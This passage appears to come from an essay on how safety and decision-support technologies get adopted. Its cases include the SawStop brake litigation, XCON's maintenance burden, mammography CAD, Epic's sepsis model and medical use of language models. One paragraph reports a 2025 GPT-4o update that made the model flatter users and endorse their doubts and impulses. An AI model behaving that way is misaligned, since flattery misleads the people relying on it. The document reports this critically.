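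The facts were unusually favourable to this conclusion. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and obviously useful, and the court could trace the loss directly to the missing forecasts. It is much harder to prove that a patient would have recovered if the doctor had used a program that changes one decision in sixteen. One towing company had also equipped its tugs with radios. Hand wrote that there was no settled custom, and that when some owners had thought radios necessary, the court could at least say they were right and the others "too slack". His broader statement, that a precaution can be compulsory even if nobody takes it, went further than the case required.

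Medicine's traditional reliance on custom weakens this pressure. If hardly any doctors use a decision support system, a court that follows custom has no reason to blame a doctor for not using it, so low uptake remains legally safe. A court that asks what a reasonable doctor would do is freer to follow Hand's reasoning. Under either standard, early adopters of a device strengthen the case against those who have not adopted it, which gives an industry a motive to prevent anyone from adopting it first.

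### The table-saw brake

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer who invented a brake for table saws in 1999, accused manufacturers of acting on that motive. The brake detects contact between a person and the spinning blade, then stops the blade and pulls it down into the saw, so a user who might have lost a finger gets a small nick. Gass's company, SawStop, began offering licences to the major manufacturers in 2000.

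According to SawStop's complaint, as recounted in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (Agee, 2015), several manufacturers tested the brake with good results, and Ryobi agreed in January 2002 to pay a royalty starting at 3%. By June 2002, every major manufacturer had withdrawn from the discussions. SawStop alleged that they had met in October 2001 and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would, and that they then chose none. If nobody sold a saw with the brake, each manufacturer could still tell a jury that the technology was not viable.

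The manufacturers also had ordinary reasons for caution. Nobody had tested the brake in the market, and SawStop itself estimated that fitting it to all table saws could take until 2008. The brake did not prevent kickback, in which the saw throws the wood at the user, and at least one person in the industry thought it might encourage users to remove other guards. These reasons could explain the manufacturers' decision without any agreement among them.

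No court decided whether the agreement existed. The 2015 ruling found SawStop's boycott claim plausible enough to proceed but dismissed its claims that the manufacturers had manipulated safety standards. *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee, 2018) upheld the dismissal of the boycott claim because SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003 but waited until 2014, which was too late.

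That ruling describes what SawStop's vice president, David Fanning, said he heard at a meeting of defence lawyers in February 2001. By his account, a Black & Decker representative discussed how to keep evidence about SawStop's brake out of product liability cases. Fanning's understanding was that if no manufacturer adopted the brake, the industry could use this as evidence that it was not viable. This is one side's recollection, but the legal incentive not to adopt a safeguard exists whether or not anyone acted on it. AI developers could face the same incentive, since a company that adopts an effective safeguard makes it harder for its competitors to argue that the safeguard is impractical.

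The strategy, if there was one, did not always work in court. In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, a floor installer, was cutting wood on a $179 Ryobi saw when his hand slipped into the blade. He sued, arguing that a saw without flesh detection was defective. *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (Torruella, 2011) upheld the jury's award of $1.5 million, even though no major manufacturer had adopted the technology and the jury found Osorio 35% at fault.

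Under Massachusetts law, the jury could weigh how serious the danger was, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and what drawbacks it would have. Gass testified that the brake would add less than $150 to the price. Ryobi replied that it would make a cheap, portable saw bigger, heavier and much more expensive, and Gass accepted that wet wood could set the brake off by mistake. The appeals court held that no single factor, including cost, was decisive, and that an injured user could win even if no one was yet selling the safer design.

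The award was small enough that losing one lawsuit might not change a manufacturer's mind. At $150 a saw, $1.5 million would pay for brakes on only 10,000 saws. A manufacturer that sells far more saws than that for each lawsuit it loses would find it cheaper to pay damages than to add brakes, unless customers were willing to pay for them. Liability also makes a company pay only for injuries that lead to successful claims, and many injured users never sue.

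### The rule that the regulator withdrew

A regulation could have removed the advantage of waiting by making every manufacturer act at the same time. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on one in October 2011. CPSC's 2017 *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* estimated that emergency departments had treated 33,400 table-saw injuries in 2015, 92% of them probably from contact with the blade. The proposed rule would have allowed any technology that limited the cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approached the blade at one metre per second.

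CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2019) shows that commissioners voted four to one to have staff prepare a final rule. The commission published a revised proposal in November 2023 but never finished it. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, and any future rule would have to start with a new proposal. Acting chairman Peter Feldman, who had voted with the majority in 2019, announced the plan to withdraw it.

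The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' association, had campaigned against the rule. Its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* warned that the price of saws would more than double and that some manufacturers might leave the market. The predicted price increase is plausible for the cheapest saws, since adding $150 to the price of Osorio's $179 model would have raised it by 84% before any redesign. It is much less plausible for large workshop saws, which already cost far more.

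Patents were another obstacle. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the Federal Trade Commission objected to requiring manufacturers to use one company's patented technology. The consumer group, which put the cost of blade injuries at more than $4 billion a year, still wanted the rule. The rule would have protected users, but it would also have given SawStop, which had been selling its own saws since 2004, great power over its competitors. Without the rule, an American manufacturer can still sell a saw with no brake and defend the design in individual lawsuits.

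## The cost of keeping a system correct

MYCIN never reached a hospital ward, so nobody had to update its knowledge of antibiotics as new drugs came out. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON daily through the 1980s to check and complete computer orders, while the products it described kept changing. Other companies watched XCON closely, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that for several years it was the only expert system in commercial use by which they could judge the technology's value.

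### What XCON did

DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for a VAX minicomputer had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Some orders left out a needed part, and others included incompatible parts. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs and failed.

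John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, called R1, with less than a year of one person's work. It worked forwards from the customer's order. Each rule applied to a particular situation in the partly finished design and extended the design. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives the example of a rule for a disk drive with two ports. If the drive is unassigned and two suitable controllers have nothing attached to them, the rule connects the drive to both.

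In late 1979 six experts checked the program's output on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott corrected the rules responsible, and DEC expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right before long. But McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which were not the program's fault: mistakes in the data people typed in and misunderstandings by the person reporting. That leaves faults in very roughly 24% of orders, the same rate as the 12 mistakes in 50 orders found in 1979. Correcting those 12 had helped little, because new orders exposed different gaps and the average order had grown more complex.

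XCON's accuracy did improve, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching note *Configuration with R1/XCon*. An estimate like this depends heavily on how many errors the technical editors would have made without the program, but even a fraction of those savings would have paid for the 12-person group DEC set up in 1980 to look after XCON.

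### Twelve rules a day

Each new component needed an entry of eight to ten facts in XCON's database, and often new rules about where it could go and what else it required. People also changed their minds about what the program should do. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, even though this was one of the main reasons for building it. The factory preferred to assemble what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. The fix took about 50 rules. Of the about 350 rules XCON gained in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps revealed by the problem reports. Most of the others gave it new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's computer room.

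| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for the experts' test |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a first rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of DEC's US assembly plants |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Second rewrite under way |
| 1989 | 10,000 | Used alongside several related systems |

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 per working day. Changes were more frequent around product launches, and some must have been trivial.

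DEC's products set this pace, so better programming could not have slowed it. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a later system for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed nearly as fast. The engineers did not control the timing either. If the configurator was not ready when a new product came out, customers could not order the product through it.

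### How one changed rule breaks another

Rule-based programs were supposed to be easy to extend, since each rule includes the conditions for applying it. In practice, the rules depended on one another. XCON's language, OPS, compared every rule with the current state of the design at each step. When several rules matched, it generally chose one that used all the same facts as another plus at least one more, on the assumption that this rule dealt with a special case.

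In a hypothetical case, a maintainer adds a rule for a new cabinet. If the cabinet is present, a disk drive is unassigned and two controllers are free, the rule connects the drive to the first controller and keeps the second in reserve. The maintainer has ordinary drives in mind, but the rule also matches a drive with two ports. An older rule would have connected that drive to both controllers, but OPS selects the new rule because it also checks for the cabinet. Orders that combine this drive with this cabinet are now configured incorrectly, although nobody has changed the older rule.

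The effects of a change can also spread from step to step. In the 1980 version, an average rule could lead directly to any of three others. A change to one rule could therefore affect three rules at the next step, up to nine at the second and up to 27 at the third. An average order took more than 1,000 steps. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, lists among the usual difficulties of large rule-based programs rules that fire when they should not and rules that run in the wrong order. It traces these problems to the way the programming language chooses the next rule and to programmers' limited awareness of that process.

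The obvious protection is to retest the whole program after each change. In 1979 the experts took about 58 hours to check 50 orders, so DEC could not realistically have asked them to repeat this 12 times a day. A computer can rerun old orders and compare the results with stored answers, but the stored answers also go out of date when the products change.

### Rewriting XCON in RIME

McDermott's team had already rewritten the program once, in 1980. The rewrite took about four person-months and cut 750 rules to 500, partly by merging rules that did the same job. McDermott thought the team had to add knowledge piece by piece, because experts remembered what they knew only when they saw the program make a mistake. But this also left the rules tangled and hard for a maintainer to read, and he expected the program to need at least one more rewrite.

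By 1987 DEC was writing a successor to XCON in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". Programmers had often controlled the order of XCON's work indirectly, by adding conditions to rules. In RIME, they had to declare what each rule was for, such as proposing a next step, rejecting a proposal or carrying one out. A maintainer who added a proposal could look for the rules that might reject it, instead of searching all 6,200. DEC also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, because the product knowledge had become too much for one person.

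Soloway and colleagues found that the old XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Its successor was still unfinished when they assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, so they could not measure how much work RIME would save. Even if RIME made each change easier, the number of changes would stay the same.

### How XCON ended

Two years after the assessment, XCON was still in use despite having more than 10,000 rules, and DEC was reporting savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. XCON seems to have gone out of use in the early 1990s, but there is little good evidence for the date and even less for the reasons.

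By then DEC was in trouble. Flood, a technology journalist writing when Compaq took over the company in 1998, attributed its fall to a shift of power in the late 1980s from the computer firms around Boston to Silicon Valley. Customers were turning from minicomputers to smaller machines, many of which came in standard configurations, and a program that configures made-to-order VAX systems is of little use when few people order them. Nokia's DXCON went out of use for a similar reason. High upkeep may have made XCON easier to give up once the savings shrank, but the main cause was more likely the decline of DEC's business.

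XCON is better evidence of what upkeep costs an owner who is willing to pay for it. One person built a usable version in under a year. DEC then assigned 12 people to it, though part of their work was extending it to other computers. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's insider account from DEC, says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The first maintainers did not know the programming language and needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over. DEC later trained new staff with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

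Few owners saved enough to justify this much work, which helps explain why Gill found that commercial systems fell out of use when their developers left or when development gave way to maintenance. Owners of legal expert systems could not even plan the work. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) explains that the law changes at unpredictable intervals, and says that the difficulty of keeping up had limited the practical use of these systems.

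### Drift in systems that learn from data

A system that learns from data has no rules to rewrite, but it can still lose accuracy as the world changes and the patterns it learned go out of date. This is called drift. One well-measured example is EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery, which was derived from European patients who had operations in 1995. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant et al., 2013) compared its predictions with what happened to British patients between 2001 and 2011. Hospital deaths fell from about 4% of patients to under 3%, while the average predicted risk rose from under 6% to over 7% because surgeons were operating on older and sicker people. By the end of that period, the formula predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

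When XCON made a mistake, the diagrams were wrong and someone at the factory could fill in a report. EuroSCORE's error, like the benefit of the chest pain formula, was visible only in the results of many patients. Until someone checked those results, a hospital that used EuroSCORE as a benchmark would have concluded that its surgeons were unusually good.

Sudden changes are easier to spot, provided somebody is watching. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the kind of patients it was treating. The hospital had a committee with the authority to do this. A hospital without one can depend, as DEC's first maintainers did, on people elsewhere who understand the system. It may also lack the developer's training data.

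Retraining on recent data can correct drift, but it creates a problem similar to XCON's interacting rules. A learned model weighs all its inputs together, so changing one can alter the weight of the rest. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) sum this up in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "changing anything changes everything." Suppose an update raises the number of cases a model gets right from 900 to 920 out of 1,000. It may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30. Users who had learned when to distrust the old version will not expect the 30 new errors, so tests after an update need to check for new errors as well as average accuracy.

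### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer also generally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that needs regular retraining, this gives the manufacturer a reason to leave an outdated version in place.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, as part of a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass and how users will receive it. The manufacturer also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect one another. For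 example, the manufacturer of a program that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and test whether the new version misses more tumours than before. It could then release the new version without further review, but only if it passed this test.

The scheme removes a delay, but the manufacturer still has to collect the data and run the tests. It also covers only foreseen changes that keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on new scans easily qualifies, but the scheme probably would not cover a request like the one from DEC's factory manager, who wanted the program to stop doing what its designers had built it to do.

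### Do language models lower the cost?

Some of this work takes much less effort with language models. Today, a company that configures computers could give a model its current parts catalogue and instructions in ordinary English, then replace the catalogue when the products change. Nobody would need the three months that DEC's programmers spent learning OPS.

The catalogue still has to be right, because a language model that reads an outdated guide will give outdated advice. DEC had no single source for the facts about its 420 VAX components, and collecting them took three months of work. At AT&T, Wright and colleagues found ordering information scattered across engineering drawings, paper guides and informal spreadsheets, which often disagreed because only the drawings were up to date. Some restrictions came from the marketing department, so nobody could have worked them out from the equipment.

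Companies that use a language model usually rent it from a developer, and the developer can change it for reasons of its own. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination, much as XCON's rules could interact. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

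An AI system's behaviour can change even when nobody intends to change the model. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that run its Claude models had made some answers worse over the previous weeks. Its evaluations had not detected the decline users were complaining about.

A business customer can often keep a model from changing by choosing a fixed version, but only until the developer retires that version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Each time a developer retires a version, the customer has to repeat its tests on a new one at a time it did not choose.

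Language models therefore lower the cost of writing knowledge down and shift much of the remaining cost to testing. DEC knew which rules it had changed and could check those first when an order came out wrong. A company that rents a model may learn only that there is a new version, so it has to test every task it uses the model for. If it skips these tests, it saves money until an update changes something that matters to it.

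## Payment, purchasing and systems adopted on weak evidence

A company that doesn't test a rented model itself is relying on the developer's tests. American hospitals and clinics have relied on developers' tests of medical software in the same way, and some programs became routine before anyone independent had checked whether they helped. Other programs passed demanding tests, but hardly anyone used them. The table sorts systems by how much people used them and by whether they had first done well on new cases like those in practice.

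| | Routinely used | Little used or soon dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Good results on realistic cases came first | PUFF; XCON | MYCIN; the chest pain formula; autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease; the Sedasys sedation machine |
| Such results were missing or poor | Detection software for mammograms; the first Epic sepsis model; general language models in medicine | The Leeds program in five of seven North Western districts |

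Some of these placements are debatable. The Leeds program did well at Leeds and worse on other hospitals' patients, so its place in the table depends on the hospital. The cases are well known rather than a random sample, so the table can't show how often good evidence leads to use. It also leaves out failures that nobody wrote about, as do the published counts of expert systems.

### Detection software for mammograms

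Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether each mark matters. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, after promising results on sets of selected mammograms. In 2001, radiologists were using CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms in the United States. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

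Most of Medicare's payment for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography was for the equipment. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the new rate as $19.13 per mammogram, with $3.31 for the radiologist's work and $15.82 for the technical part. At that rate, a clinic that owned the software and ran it on 10,000 mammograms a year would collect about $158,000 a year for the technical part, whether or not it found more cancers.

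Payment was probably not the only cause. Clinics were replacing film with digital images in the same years, which made CAD easier to run. But the software had been on sale with the regulator's approval for three years before the increase, and few clinics had wanted it.

Evidence from ordinary practice appeared while the software was spreading. Seven facilities in three states installed it between 1998 and 2002. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after installation, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the increase could be due to chance. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found less harm. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%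 at the centres that adopted the software, and sensitivity did not change.

These studies included film mammograms and radiologists who were still learning to use CAD, so they might understate its benefit. Lehman and colleagues addressed both problems by studying 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and repeating the analysis without each radiologist's first year of CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. With CAD, they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more invasive cancers.

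Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Over-reliance could explain this, since a radiologist who expects the software to mark every cancer may look less carefully at unmarked areas. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Radiologists may also have used CAD on harder cases, since the mammograms were not assigned at random. However, at least half of these radiologists used CAD for more than 90% of their mammograms, so they had little opportunity to reserve it for harder cases.

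The ratio of false marks to extra cancers found helps explain why the early laboratory results did not carry over to clinical practice. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. It would also make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, which the radiologist would have to dismiss without also dismissing the mark on the extra cancer. A test set with many cancers makes this task look much easier than it is.

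Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. By their figures, radiologists were using it to read about 26 million screening mammograms a year, so it cost roughly $15 per mammogram. That is plausible, since by then Medicare paid about $7 for CAD on each mammogram and many private insurers paid over $20.

The negative studies had little effect on purchasing. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* explains that the separate billing codes for CAD ended in 2017. Mammography codes now cover the examination with or without the software. Clinics no longer received extra payment for each use, but those that already owned CAD had no financial reason to switch it off.

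### The sepsis model inside the record system

In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used electronic record software from Epic Systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2018 Epic released a model within that software to warn staff about sepsis. It was a logistic regression, like the chest pain formula, built on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model calculated a risk score from data already in the record, so staff didn't have to open a separate program or type anything in, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

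Epic's sepsis prediction model was widely used, but it performed poorly in its first large independent test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its main measure is the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

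According to figures from the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, or about 6,900. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

The gap came partly from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score can rise because the doctor has acted. In a test on old records, that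 rise looks like a successful prediction, even though an alert on the ward would give the doctor no new information.

A second Michigan study, covering 77,000 adults, supports this explanation. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected it. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external tests of the model have produced areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

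Hospitals had several reasons to adopt the model without testing it. Guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and the model came from Epic, a supplier they already used. Epic also gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, according to a July 2021 investigation by the news site STAT, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Some hospitals told STAT that patients had benefited after staff refined the sepsis model, but that this work took at least a year.

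Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which a hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the versions, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

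| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site. It also remained fairly accurate when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, so its accuracy didn't come only from cases doctors already suspected. But staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

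These results came from hospitals that had adjusted the model before switching it on, so they don't show how it performs without adjustment. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because they began in the first hour, before an essential blood test was available. It did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan test and three years after the second version came out. An organisation that switches has to retrain and check the new version, and it can avoid that work by leaving the old one running. The effort that stops some organisations from adopting a good system can therefore also keep others using a poor one.

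### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. The program IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor reading the images. Its developer had to show that it worked before selling it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 900 patients, the program detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, and that the FDA approved it in April 2018.

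Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 patients screened have the disease. At the trial's rates, the program would refer 87 of them, miss 13, and also refer about 84 patients without it. Nearly half of the referrals would be false alarms. These are easier to tolerate than false sepsis alerts that interrupt a nurse, because they lead to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have regularly anyway.

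Several supposed obstacles to medical AI were then removed. The manufacturer accepted liability by contract, which is rare. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association supported autonomous screening in its 2020 standards of care. The body that sets quality measures for American health plans also agreed to count these examinations, and in 2021 a billing code let clinics charge for them.

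There is also good evidence that the program reaches patients who would otherwise go unexamined. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to have the AI examination during a clinic visit or be referred to an eye doctor. All of the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second within six months. The result partly reflects convenience, which the program is meant to provide, since the first group could be examined on the spot and the second had to make another trip. The manufacturer was one of the institutions taking part in the trial.

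Use has still been low. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found 15,097 claims for autonomous eye screening up to June 2023. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) cites an analysis of 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed IDx-DR. If those clinics had produced all the claims Wu et al. found, they would have averaged about 15 patients each. The clinic and claim counts come from different dates, and the claims data do not cover every patient, but the counts suggest many clinics with the program rarely used it.

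A payment code did much less for eye screening than for mammography. A clinic that bought CAD earned extra money from an examination it was already doing. A general practice that starts eye screening has to buy a camera, train somebody to take the photographs and fit them into the visit. It also needs eye specialists who can see the patients it refers. The eye screening code is also newer, and CAD took several years after the 2002 increase to become common. Claims data from 2024 onwards could show that eye screening has grown considerably.

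### Doctors and general language models

No regulator asked for a trial before doctors started using ChatGPT. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British GPs in 2024 and found that 20% used generative AI in their clinical work, rising to 25% in a repeat survey in 2025. An American Medical Association survey published in February 2025 found that 66% of US doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% the year before, but these figures include tools for billing and other paperwork as well as specialised medical software.

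These surveys count a GP who once asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter the same as one who consults it about every difficult diagnosis. Even so, one in four British GPs is far more than the handful who used the ECASS cancer calculator. A doctor can start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer to buy or install anything.

Most of the testing behind this use resembled an exam. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 519 studies and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Many of the others gave the models questions from medical exams. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reported a randomised experiment with 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group,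 so the doctors with access often did not benefit from the good advice available to them.

Better evidence came later from clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patient-reported recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI helped run the study. Penda had also built the tool into its record system and trained staff to use it, so the result is weak evidence about doctors who open a chatbot in a separate window.

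Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a doctor using one today probably gets better advice than these studies measured. Still, hundreds of thousands of doctors were using AI before researchers had much evidence about its effect on patients, which is the reverse of what happened with IDx-DR.

### Does danger slow adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models won't necessarily cause a sudden change in how people work. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

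Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on dangerous uses comes partly from an earlier list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as who will commit another crime. Most of these applications still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because developers find it hard to anticipate every way a complex model could fail in use. Regulation, including the FDA's control of medical devices, also holds complex models back.

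They give the Epic sepsis model as an example of a complex system whose errors escaped testing. It supports their point about testing but not their point about speed, because hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before an independent test revealed its weaknesses. The model was also a form of regression, a family of methods they describe as simple and interpretable, and its errors came from the inputs Epic chose and the way Epic defined sepsis. Regulation did not slow its adoption either, since the FDA did not authorise any AI tool for sepsis until 2024.

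CAD is a harder case for them, because it is a regulated medical device used to look for cancer, and its use rose from under 5% of screening mammograms to about three-quarters in seven years. They could reply that CAD changed very little, since radiologists made every decision and evidently ignored most of its marks. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If a dangerous use counts as adoption only once the software really influences decisions, then surveys, sales and installation figures can never refute the prediction.

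Autonomous eye screening fits the prediction better. The program needed a trial and a regulator's decision to reach the market, and five years later few patients had used it. But most of that delay came after the FDA had accepted that the program was safe enough to sell, so fear of errors cannot be the whole explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations change slowly even when nothing dangerous is involved, which fits this case better. They cite factories, which gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. A general practice that has to find room for a retinal camera has the same problem on a smaller scale.

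Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for general AI use are now old. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to the new figure, though, because someone who asks one question a week counts as a weekly user.

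In these medical cases, the software's formal role explains how quickly it was adopted better than the danger of a mistake does. A missed cancer or an untreated case of sepsis is at least as serious as a missed case of diabetic eye disease. But CAD, the Epic model and chatbots all leave the decision to a doctor, and hospitals and regulators accepted them on weaker evidence than they required of a program that decides alone. This would be sensible if doctors reliably caught the software's mistakes. The radiologists who found fewer cancers with CAD, and the doctors who gained almost nothing from GPT-4's good advice, are reasons to test that assumption before relying on it.

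## Uptake of safety tools by AI developers and their customers

Medicare paid clinics to run detection software on mammograms, but hardly anyone pays an AI developer for using a safety tool to prevent a cyberattack. The developer pays for the tool, while most of the benefit goes to people who have never dealt with the company. Its decision to adopt the tool therefore depends partly on how much of the harm from an attack it would suffer itself.

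### The adopter's calculation

In the simplest version, a self-interested adopter will take up a safety tool voluntarily if:

s × H > C

Here H is the harm the tool would prevent in a year, measured in money and weighted by its probability. A share s of that harm falls on the adopter through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own business. C is the safety cost, which is the money, time or capability the adopter gives up.

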